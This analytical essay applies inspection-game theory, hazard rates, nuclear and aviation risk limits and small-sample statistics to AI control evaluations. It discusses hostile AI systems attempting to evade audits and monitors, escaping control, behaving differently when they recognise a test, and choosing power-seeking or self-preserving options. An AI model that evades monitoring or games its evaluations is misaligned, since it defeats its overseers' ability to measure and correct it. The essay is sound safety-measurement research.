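Game theorists have long studied how an inspector should spread a few inspections over a longer period. Dresher (1962) examined the problem for the RAND Corporation in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. The inspector might be checking weapons coming off an assembly line under a treaty that limits production, or earth tremors that could be secret nuclear tests. Dresher assumed that the other side may tamper with whatever the inspector samples from, so ordinary sampling theory is not enough. Nuclear inspectors also took an interest in the approach, and an IAEA manual has a section on game-theoretic results.

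A control evaluation can be a game of the same kind. The company chooses its safeguards and its plan for auditing, the red team chooses an attack, and the score depends on whether a catastrophe follows. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. The company looks for the plan that scores best against the red team's most damaging reply. Game theorists call that guaranteed score the value of the game.

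In Dresher's basic game, the other side commits at most one violation. The inspector scores +1 for catching it, −1 for missing it and 0 if no violation occurs. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) calls his treatment a landmark in the field.

The smallest interesting case has two periods and one inspection. The other side can see whether the inspector has already come. If the inspector uses the inspection in the first period, the second is unprotected. If the inspector saves it, the second period is safe, because any violation there would lead to a certain catch. The inspector's scores are:

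| | Violation in period 1 | No violation in period 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect in period 1 | +1 | −1 |
| Save the inspection | −1 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the inspector comes in the first period. Against a violation in that period the average score is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Otherwise it is −p, because the inspector loses a point whenever the inspection is already gone. Raising p improves the first figure and worsens the second, so the best guarantee comes where they are equal:

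2p − 1 = −p, which gives p = 1/3

Both figures are then −1/3, which is the value of the game. The inspector comes in the first period with probability 1/3 and in the second with probability 2/3. Any fixed plan the other side could predict would guarantee only −1.

Larger games work the same way, one period at a time. Let v(n, m) be the value with n periods and m inspections left. The inspector again picks p so that a violation now and no violation now lead to the same average score:

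p − (1 − p) = p × v(n − 1, m − 1) + (1 − p) × v(n − 1, m)

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves a more general version of this equation. For Dresher's game, with fewer inspections than periods, his solution becomes

v(n, m) = −C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)]

For two periods and one inspection, this gives −1/(1 + 2) = −1/3, as before. With ten periods, one inspection gives −0.82, five give −0.20 and nine give −0.001.

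For 1,000 periods and 20 inspections, the game's value to the inspector is −0.96. Simple random sampling would catch a violation 2% of the time and miss it 98% of the time, which gives the same average payoff, 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96. The optimal schedule gains the inspector almost nothing over random sampling because all the periods look alike. A monitor that distinguishes suspicious tasks from ordinary ones helps far more than a better schedule. Von Stengel suggests an extension in which the number of "suspicious events" replaces the fixed number of periods, which would be closer to what an AI developer needs.

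Dresher's scoring also differs from S because it rewards a catch more than a period with no violation, while S counts both as deployments without a catastrophe. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, score a catch as 1, a miss as 0 and no violation as some number q between them. Setting q to ½ gives Dresher's game on a different scale, and setting it to 1 gives the game that matches S, if every missed violation is a catastrophe. The value of the game with q = 1 is the number of inspections divided by the number of periods, and random sampling is an optimal plan. For the company, that value is 20/1,000, the same 2% as at the beginning.

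Three other results are useful to a company planning its audits.

The inspector does better if the other side cannot see whether an inspection has happened. In the game with two periods, the inspector can then toss a coin to choose which period to inspect, catch a violation half the time and score 0 on average instead of −1/3. Avenhaus and Krieger also calculate this advantage for other payoffs. A company can probably hide its audits from an AI system more easily than an inspector can hide a visit to a missile factory.

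Von Stengel allows for several violations, such as a series of thefts that together yield enough material for a bomb. He proves that the best inspection schedule is the same for any number of intended violations, as long as the game ends when the inspector catches a violation and the penalty is proportional to what the violator would have gained from it. The inspector can therefore follow the schedule without knowing how many violations the other side intends or whether an earlier one went undetected.

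The inspector can also publish the probabilities as long as each random draw stays secret, which fits the conservative assumption that a hostile system knows the safeguards. If catching a violation is bad for both sides, publishing the probabilities helps, because in von Stengel's model the other side then obeys the rules for as long as any inspections remain. However, this benefit depends on deterrence, and a control evaluation does not credit the company for attacks that the safeguards might have deterred.

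Dresher's game is simple enough for a mathematician to prove which reply is the most damaging. A red team facing a real monitor and real code can only search for that reply and may miss it, so its score does not guarantee a limit on the damage.

### How accurate the reviewers have to be

An audit may select a bad task that the reviewer then fails to recognise as bad. The methods differ in how they deal with this possibility.

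| Method | What it assumes about the check |
|---|---|
| Risk-limiting audit | A full hand count finds the true winner |
| IAEA sampling | Measurements contain errors, so recognising a defect has its own probability |
| Dresher's game | An inspection at the time of a violation always catches it |
| The ceiling s/(s + c) | c already allows for what reviewers miss |

The assumption about hand counts is reasonable, since most people can read a ballot. The IAEA does not assume that its measurements are perfect. The training course on sampling plans distinguishes the probability of selecting an item from the probability of identifying a defect in it. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), a country can conceal a diversion if the measurements are poor enough. Dresher makes the most optimistic assumption, that an inspection during a violation always detects it, but later versions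 of the game relax this. Ferguson and Melolidakis describe one in which the inspector's reward for inspecting during a violation can represent the probability of detecting it.

AI developers are in a worse position than any of these inspectors because they have no equivalent of a set of scales, and an expert can read code carefully and still miss a flaw. Suppose the company's reviewers recognise 80% of the bad tasks they see. Random audits would then catch a single bad task 1.6% of the time instead of 2%, and audits guided by the monitor's ranking would catch it 48% of the time (60% × 80%). If s stays at 1%, the ceiling on the total risk with the monitor's ranking rises from 1.6% to 2.0%. If the reviewers recognise only 30% of bad tasks, the chance of catching one falls to 18% and the ceiling rises to 5.3%.

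The company can measure this rate by slipping known bad tasks into the reviewers' work, but the planted tasks have to be as hard to recognise as real bad ones.

Reviewers can also raise false alarms, and under the stopping rule each one would end a harmless deployment. If reviewers wrongly flag 1% of honest tasks, 20 audits of honest work will produce at least one false alarm 18% of the time. A company that loses a month's work this way about every six months will be tempted to demand stronger proof before it stops, and its reviewers will then miss more real attempts. The IAEA's advisers set a target for false alarms as well as for detection, and a company that relies on a stopping rule should probably do the same.

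## The case for measuring risk per year instead

The calculations so far cover one month of work, but a company that gets through the month safely will normally want to start another. For this reason, reliability engineers and safety regulators attach a duration to most failure probabilities. Without a duration, nobody can compare two probabilities or add them up.

Suppose company A reports S = 99% for a one-week deployment and company B reports S = 98% for a six-month deployment. If both carry on in the same way for a year, A has a 41% risk of catastrophe and B has a 4% risk, even though A reported the higher S.

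### The hazard rate

The hazard rate, λ, is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. It can change over time, as a person's chance of dying in the next year does: it is fairly high at birth, very low in childhood and high again in old age. If λ stays constant, the probability of reaching time t without a catastrophe is

S(t) = e^(−λt)

If λ changes over time, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the hazard accumulated over the whole period and replaces λt. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a hazard of 1% a month for a year. The accumulated hazard is 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is about 11%.

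This is nearly the same formula as e^(−Np) for a deployment of N tasks. A company that does n tasks a year with a risk of p each has a yearly hazard rate of np. In the running example that is 12,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.12. The conversion works only if the company also states how many tasks it does a year.

| Claim | S over a month | S over a year | S over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% for a one-month deployment | 99% | 89% | 30% |
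| 99% for a one-year deployment | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The table assumes that the company repeats the same work with the same safeguards and each month brings a new risk of the same size. On those assumptions, a company that quotes a 99% safety probability for a month accepts about twelve times the hazard of one that quotes 99% for a year.

Hazard rates are also easy to add, which is useful to a regulator responsible for many companies. If 50 companies each run one deployment a month with S = 99%, their hazards add up to about 0.5 a month. The regulator should expect a catastrophe about every two months, even though each company can correctly say that its own deployment is 99% safe.

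### Failure on demand and failure per hour

Engineers do use probabilities without a duration for some equipment. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, includes both kinds of measure. An emergency shutdown valve may sit idle for years, so engineers state the probability that it fails when needed. A speed control on a machine works all the time, so they state its rate of dangerous failures per hour. Equipment that is needed more than once a year has to meet an hourly limit instead of a limit on the probability of failure each time.

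The standard has four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

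A per-deployment figure resembles a probability of failure on demand, which has no unit of time. A control evaluation measures what happens if the system attacks, much as a test of a shutdown valve measures what happens in an emergency. Converting the valve's figure into a yearly rate requires knowing how often emergencies happen. If the valve fails in 1 out of 100 emergencies and the plant has an emergency every ten years, the risk of an emergency in which the valve fails is 1 in 1,000 per year.

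However, emergencies in a well-run plant are rare, while a hostile system doing 1,000 tasks a month could attempt something harmful every day. By the standard's dividing line, safeguards against such a system belong in the hourly column. A 1% chance of failure per month qualifies for level 1 if the whole month counts as one demand, but spread over the month's 730 hours it is about 1.4 in 100,000 per hour, which is too high even for level 1.

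The comparison is loose, because IEC 61508 mainly covers faults rather than intelligent opponents, and the 1% is conditional on the system being hostile. But it shows that a safeguard can pass or fail depending on whether evaluators consider how often it will have to work.

### Where the nuclear and aviation limits came from

Nuclear regulators managed without such numbers until the 1970s. They argued that the physical barriers around a reactor would contain even the worst accident. In 1966 experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that a meltdown was unlikely enough, so they needed an estimate of its probability. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first systematic estimate, drew heavy criticism, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew part of its support in 1979. Yet the study found that fairly minor faults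 contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on, and the Three Mile Island accident later that year began with minor faults.

The Commission now aims for core damage to happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. One hundred reactors that just met this objective would average one damaged core per century. In 1986, the Commission decided that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. Core damage is easier to estimate than deaths, so the Commission derived the core damage target from those goals and adopted it as a stand-in for them.

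*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) cites a US Federal Aviation Administration limit: a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived the number from accident records, which showed roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, about a tenth of them caused by faults in the aircraft's own systems. New aircraft were to do no worse, which allowed one such accident in ten million hours. The regulators then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance equally among them.

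Murray and colleagues equate the limit with one catastrophe in 114,155 aircraft-years. That figure is right for a single kind of failure in an aircraft that flies continuously. For all 100 kinds together, the limit would be one catastrophe in about 1,140 aircraft-years, which is still very safe.

AI developers have no comparable accident record, but a regulator could copy the nuclear method. An American's risk of dying in an accident is very roughly 1 in 2,000 per year, so the method would limit the added risk from AI to 0.1% of that, or 1 in 2 million. If an AI catastrophe would kill one person in every thousand, the yearly risk of a catastrophe could be as high as 1 in 2,000. If it would kill everyone, the limit would be 1 in 2 million. The running example's 11% a year is far above both limits, though it would be lower if it accounted for the possibility that the system may not be hostile.

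### As low as reasonably practicable

British regulators can require operators to reduce risk even after they meet a numerical limit. In the UK nuclear industry, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, the operator has to show that the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. The idea comes from a 1949 court case about a miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed.

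Suppose a company's risk of a catastrophe is 1% a year, which just meets its limit, and a catastrophe would cost $1 billion. Hiring more reviewers would cost $200,000 a year and halve the risk, which saves an expected $5 million a year. Under ALARP the company has to hire them, although it already meets its limit. If halving the risk cost $50 million a year, ten times the expected saving, the company could probably refuse.

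Feakins and colleagues, who study safety assurance at the University of York, recommend the ALARP principle for AI. They point out that if a deployment has even a tiny chance of ending human civilisation, the severity of the harm seems infinite and an ordinary risk assessment breaks down. They think ALARP eases this problem by letting whoever is responsible for the risk stop reducing it at some point. But ALARP seems to help only once somebody has put a finite value on the loss. If the harm is infinite, no cost is disproportionate to reducing its probability, and the company could never stop adding safeguards.

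A longer deployment window would not satisfy the York researchers either. They object that Clymer and colleagues' safety case for a deployment window rests mostly on the developer having tested a finished system and found nothing wrong. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, not because test flights did not crash. The researchers also dislike Clymer and colleagues' suggestion to turn guidelines into hard standards, because British practice is to set goals and let operators argue how they meet them. A regulator who set only a minimum S, or only a maximum yearly risk, would ignore this advice. Setting a limit and requiring risk below it to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) would be closer to what British nuclear operators already do.

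### Numerical limits for AI

Most AI companies have no numerical limit of either kind. Their safety frameworks usually set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises to add safeguards. These thresholds describe what a model can do, so a company can know that its model has crossed one without knowing how likely a disaster is. They differ in this way from safety integrity levels, which are required failure rates, though Feakins and colleagues see a possible parallel between the two.

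The wording of the thresholds can also be vague. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a model that offers "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon. The phrase identifies a real danger, but two regulators could easily disagree about whether a given model had reached it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 3% for defining how much risk the company would tolerate. The reviewers wanted a maximum for each kind of risk, ideally stated as a probability and a severity in money or lives. They acknowledged that the science is immature, but a company that deploys a model accepts some level of risk anyway, so it might as well state that level.

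Many companies also judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that companies use different baselines. If the baseline is the previous model, ten releases that each add 0.1 percentage points will raise the risk by one point, even though no single release looks alarming.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, in July criticized even the fuller frameworks for sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds. It advised Anthropic to adopt quantitative thresholds tied to risk, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable and tiered by risk. A minimum S for each deployment would follow this advice about as well as a yearly limit, so the advice does not settle which unit to use.

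Control researchers have sometimes measured risk per year. Besides his remark about keeping catastrophic risk below 1% a year, Shlegeris gives a more detailed standard in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He imagines a very careful developer who wants less than a 1% chance that its AI systems escape in the first year of deployment, and less than a 5% chance if the model is trying pretty hard to get around the safeguards. If a model escapes only when it tries, the two limits are equally strict when there is a 20% chance that it tries. If trying is more likely, the 1% limit is stricter.

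Converting several limits to the same unit shows how far apart they are:

| Limit | As stated | Over a year, if repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Running example, given hostility | 1% a month | 11% |
| *Ten people on the inside*, given hostility | 5% in the first year | 5% |
| *Ten people on the inside*, overall | 1% in the first year | 1% |
| Clymer and colleagues' example | 0.1% per deployment window | 1.2% if the window is a month, 0.1% if it is a year |
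| Barrett and colleagues' robot maker | 1 in 10,000 over three months | 0.04% |
| US objective for reactor core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | 0.01% |

The events differ greatly. An escaped model is not necessarily a catastrophe, the robot maker's limit covers losses of only $10 million, and a damaged core may harm nobody. Still, the time unit accounts for a good part of the spread. Over a year, the running example's 99% allows more than twice as much risk as the 5% given hostility, although it sounds much more cautious. Clymer and colleagues' limit varies by a factor of twelve with the length of the window.

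Murray and colleagues, mostly at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, go further and try to calculate yearly harm. They multiply how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events, the probability that the sequence is completed, and the damage if it is. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt five cyber attacks a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $10 million. The expected damage is 100 × 5 × 2% × $10 million = $100 million a year. If an AI model raised the number of groups to 120 and the success rate to 3%, the total would be $180 million, and the model would be responsible for $80 million of it.

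Experts estimate each quantity, with a range around it, for an AI model that reaches a given score on a benchmark. A computer then draws values from those ranges many thousands of times to produce a range for the total. The result is a claim such as a 90% chance that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year. One attraction of a yearly claim is that people can eventually check it. If the risk model predicts that damage will be ten times as high next year, but losses stay about the same, something is wrong with the risk model.

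Unlike S, this method accounts for the size of the harm, and most of the attacks it covers come from people using the model rather than from the model itself. It also relies heavily on expert guesses about quantities that may change. For example, if attacks became very profitable, more criminals would attempt them, and their victims would spend more on defence.

### Whether a yearly rate can hold still

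The main objection to yearly rates for AI is that the system they describe may not exist for a year. A reactor runs for decades with much the same design, so last year's experience is a good guide to next year. An AI company may replace its model, monitor and permissions several times in a year, and the old value of S stops applying each time. A company that measures S in January and extrapolates it to December is forecasting systems it has not built yet. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to learn from older industries, but they expect many of those industries' quantitative methods to work poorly for AI because it is so uncertain.

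Gan's model shows how badly such a forecast can go wrong. It describes a race between three AI laboratories over 18 months, from the point where AI can automate machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan sets the probability of catastrophe over the whole period at 75%. That number and several others come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan says they are not estimates of the real risk. The timing of the hazard is more useful here than its size. Three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months, because the systems become much more capable very quickly.

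A 75% probability corresponds to an accumulated hazard of about 1.39. The hazard averages about 2.3% a month over the first 15 months. Someone who measured it perfectly during that time and assumed it would stay constant would expect a 7% risk over the final three months, but the risk in the model is 65%.

Gan also separates the danger of using a model of a given capability, which arises in each month of use, from the danger of training a more capable one, which arises with each step up in capability, however long the step takes. A yearly rate suits the danger from use. The danger from training is more like failure on demand, with each new model as a demand, so a company that trained twice as many new models in a year would face it twice as often.

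The total risk can fall when a project takes longer. Under a common rule, Gan's laboratories take 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe drops from 75% to about 4%, largely because safety research has more time to catch up. A regulator who counted only the months of exposure would have expected the probability to rise.

Still, the objection is stronger against a constant rate than against a yearly limit. Hazards add up whether or not they are equal, so a company could treat its limit as a budget. Suppose the limit is a total hazard of 1% per year. The company deploys one system from January to March with a measured hazard of 0.2%, then a more capable one from April to June with 0.5%. That leaves 0.3% for the second half of the year. If that is not enough, the company must use better safeguards or give the system less work. Each figure in the sum would be an ordinary per-deployment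 measurement of a system that exists, although it is hard to prove risks this small by testing.

An annual risk budget does not require anyone to predict in January what the risk will be in December. It would also let a regulator compare companies and limit their combined risk. If three laboratories each kept to 1% a year, they would together expose everyone else to a risk of about 3% a year, but none of them would have any reason to mention that total in its own safety case.

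## The case that testing cannot establish such small probabilities

A yearly risk budget with shares of 0.2% and 0.5% is only useful if someone can tell whether a system stays within its share. Reliability engineers faced this problem with aircraft and nuclear reactors, and by the early 1990s several had concluded that testing could not show complex software to be as safe as those industries required. Their reasoning applies almost unchanged to AI systems, at least for tests that involve running the system and watching for failures.

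### The rule of three

Suppose a company runs n test tasks and none of them leads to a catastrophe. If the true risk per task is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. A large p would make a clean run very unlikely, so the company can rule out, with 95% confidence, every p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest p that it cannot rule out satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, gives −np ≈ ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and so

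p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for any n above 30. A surgeon who has done an operation 100 times without a death can claim only that the risk of death is below about 3%.

To show that S is at least 99% over 1,000 tasks, a company has to show that p is at most 1 in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 test tasks without a failure.

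| Target for S over 1,000 tasks | Highest risk per task | Clean tasks needed | Whole deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 |
| 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 300 |
| 99.9% | 1 in a million | 3 million | 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 30,000 |

At one deployment a month, 300 deployments would take 25 years. The fictional robot maker, with its limit of 1 in 10,000 over three months, would need 30,000 clean three-month periods, or 7,500 years. A company can shorten this time by running many copies of an AI system at once, but checking that each task was clean is harder. At 20 audits a month, reviewers would need 1,250 years to check 300,000 tasks.

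A system that only just meets the target would also probably fail the test. At a risk of 1 in 100,000 per task, the company should expect three simulated catastrophes in 300,000 tasks and has only a 5% chance of seeing none. A system ten times safer than required would still fail about a quarter of the time. If one simulated catastrophe occurs, the company needs about 474,000 tasks instead of 300,000 to support the same claim.

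Splitting the tests by kind of task raises the bound. Suppose the work consists of ten equally common kinds of task, and the company runs 300 clean tests of each. The rule gives a bound of 1% for each kind, and so an average of 1% for the work as a whole. If the company pools the same results into 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several of these bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the 95% confidence level suggests.

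### What the software engineers concluded

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) and *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examined requirements such as aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for an average of about 10 billion hours before it failed. Engineers would wait, on average, more than a million years to see a failure if they tested one copy, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

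The requirement is not absurd. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them helps less. In a military-style command and control system for which Littlewood and Strigini give figures, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can give confidence that it has not. A company that patches its monitor every time the red team gets past it has the same difficulty, because the clean trials from before the patch tested a different monitor.

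Multiplying the failure rates of two separately tested safeguards gives their joint failure rate only if they fail independently, which is also hard to establish by testing. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, both will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But Butler and Finelli point out that if they fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would most likely not reveal a joint failure.

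The running example's hourly limit of about 1.4 in 100,000 is a much easier target than an aircraft's. Butler and Finelli would call it moderate reliability, and their argument that testing is hopeless concerns rates at least a hundred times lower. For S = 99%, then, the statistical objection is mainly about the cost of testing. It becomes much more serious for a limit like the robot maker's, or for a catastrophe that could kill a large part of humanity.

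Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, also denied ever setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Cheaper computers let engineers simulate far longer tests, but the engineers then had to trust both the simulator and whatever decided whether each output was correct. An AI company that ran 300,000 tasks and let another AI system check them would face much the same problem.

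Industrial standards also leave open whether testing can establish such small probabilities. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its strictest safety level, and recognises how hard it is to demonstrate such high reliability that way.

### What prior evidence can save

The rule of three does not use anything the company knew before the test. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of p, and updates it as results come in. Littlewood and Strigini prefer this approach because it produces a probability for the event people care about, such as a failure in the next thousand hours.

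For an observer who starts with no particular opinion, they derive a simple result. After n hours without failure, the chance of getting through another m hours is

n / (n + m)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. The same formula works approximately for tasks. To be 99% sure of completing the next 1,000 tasks without a failure, the company must first see 99,000 tasks without one. That is about a third of 300,000, because the formula averages over the possible values of p instead of using the worst plausible one.

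A stronger prior reduces the number further, but the company has to justify it. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an engineer has tested a program for 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million. They show that the engineer must have believed before the test that the chance was close to even, so the test contributes almost nothing.

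Prior evidence is more useful when it suggests that the system may have no dangerous fault at all. In their 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini argue that good engineering practice is really evidence that a system has no faults, since it aims to remove them altogether. Suppose a company is 90% sure that its system would never cause a catastrophe, but has no idea how large p is if the system could cause one. After 4,000 clean tasks, the risk over the next 1,000 is below 1% for any such p. If the company starts only 50% sure, it needs about 28,000 clean tasks to reach the same bound.

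The reduction from 300,000 tasks to 4,000 is large, but it depends on the 90%, which for a system that may be hostile is mostly a judgement that the system does not want to cause harm. Control research was supposed to make that guess unnecessary. If a hostile system behaved well whenever it recognised a test, the company would still be exactly 90% sure after a million clean tasks.

### The control researchers' reply

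Control researchers can accept all of this arithmetic, because they do not wait for the system to attempt harm. They test a system that they have made to attempt it every time. The risk per task from a hostile system is

p = (chance that a task contains an attempt) × (chance that an attempt succeeds)

If a system makes one attempt in 1,000 tasks and 1% of attempts succeed, p is 1 in 100,000. Nearly all of the 300,000 ordinary tasks needed to test this would contain no attempt. A red team supplies the attempts, so testers only have to measure the 1 in 100 chance that an attempt succeeds. By the rule of three, this takes 300 unsuccessful attempts, a thousandth of the number of ordinary tasks.

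In practice some attempts will probably succeed, and a larger success rate is easier to measure. Suppose 20 out of 400 attempts get past the safeguards. The estimate is 5%, and its standard error is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) ≈ 1.1 percentage points

With 400 attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 7%, so the true rate is probably in that range. A company can afford to run that many attempts. It can also score them reliably, because the red team knows which task it sabotaged and nobody has to search the whole batch for hidden damage.

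A success rate of 5% would not meet the target of S = 99%, but the company would find that out within 400 trials and could improve its safeguards. If the system might try more than once and being caught ends the deployment, the company can use s/(s + c) as an upper bound on the chance that any attempt succeeds. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being caught, S = 99% requires s to be at most about 0.6%. Showing this takes about 500 attempts without a success.

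This is a good reply, and it does make the statistical problem manageable. But the company now has to assume several things that 300,000 ordinary tasks would have tested directly, if the system behaved normally during them:

- The red team's attacks are about as good as the system's own would be.
- The number of attempts is limited, or a catch really does end the deployment.
- The test tasks and safeguards match the real ones.
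- Other evidence covers catastrophes that nobody intends.

Honest mistakes involve no attempts that the company could supply in testing, so the rule of three applies to them in full unless the company finds another way to make them more frequent.

The first item is harder to quantify. Jones, Tong and colleagues note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that deliberately searching for a bad behaviour can go wrong in two ways. The search may find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, or it may miss real ones because it looks in the wrong place or stops before finding the worst case.

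Littlewood and Strigini suggest keeping the assumptions visible by giving them a probability of their own. If A stands for "the assumptions hold", and the company cautiously counts any violation as a failure, then

P(catastrophe) ≤ P(catastrophe | A) × P(A) + (1 − P(A))

Suppose the red team's results put the risk at no more than 1% if the evaluation's assumptions hold, and the company is 95% sure that they do. The overall bound is then 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%. Most of that comes from doubt about the assumptions, so another thousand red-team attempts would hardly change it. The 6% figure is close to the lower end of the 5% to 20% that Redwood Research considers realistic when an evaluation reports less than 1%.

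A good track record could justify more confidence in the assumptions, but it would have to be long. Littlewood and Strigini use a standard formula for the chance that a method will work next time, given n successes in n uses and no prior opinion: (n + 1)/(n + 2). If all ten of a company's control evaluations had turned out to be right, the formula would still give a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh was wrong.

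### Forecasting from small samples

Some researchers have tried to estimate rare failures without making the system attempt them. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, use the fact that a language model can answer the same query in different ways. If a model refuses a harmful request 999 times and complies once, a single test will almost certainly miss the failure, but the query has a failure probability of about 0.1%. They measure this probability for each query in a small set and examine how the highest values grow with the size of the set.

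Suppose the worst query in 100 has a failure probability of 1 in 10^4, and the worst in 1,000 has a failure probability of 1 in 10^3. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Jones and colleagues found a pattern that implies it should fall by another quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The worst query in 10,000 would then fail 1 time in 10^2.25, or 0.6% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 2% of the time. In practice, they fit a line to the ten highest values. Their method is based on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to predict the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

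The main experiment tested four Claude models on 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict results for a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries was too low 72% of the time.

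They also forecast the probability of at least one failure in a whole deployment, which is 1 − S if each failure counts as a catastrophe. Their forecasts from 1,000 queries for deployments of up to 500,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average. With errors of that size, when the forecast is 1%, the true probability could easily be 0.05% or 20%. Such forecasts are useful for deciding what to investigate, but not for showing that a system meets a 1% limit.

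Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword as a stand-in for a harmful answer. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of about 1.5. They also gave a model different instructions about its role and forecast how many sets of instructions would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts were off by a factor of about 11.

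The method does not handle a system that deliberately behaves differently in testing and in real use. It assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same source, and Jones and colleagues say they did not study what happens when the sources differ. If a system waits for a signal that never appears in the test queries, the highest failure probabilities in the test provide no evidence of what it will do when the signal arrives.

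### Making rare answers common

The forecasts need a good estimate of the failure probability for each query, and getting one by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed that a few samples can miss many failures. They gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most predictable answer to each, but it complied at least once with 74% when they sampled 10,000 answers per request.

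To reduce the cost, they use a technique called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal signals so that it gives harmful answers much more often, and then correct for the alteration. For k sampled answers, the estimate is

risk ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(x) × P_original(x) / P_altered(x)

where h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 if it is not. Suppose half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of those. The original model's failure rate is then 1/2 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

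Angell and colleagues found that this gave about the same results as ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. They could not check much smaller estimates against ordinary sampling, because 10,000 ordinary samples without a harmful answer only show that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Some of their estimates are far below that, including one of 5 in a trillion.

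Small changes in wording also changed the estimates greatly. For one request, the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would comply rose from about 1 in a million to 19% after another model rephrased the request without trying to trick Phi-4. A reliable estimate for one query may therefore be a poor guide to a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues got better results with many queries at once. They used estimates from 30% of a set of 7,725 rephrased requests to predict the worst cases in the other 70% fairly well.

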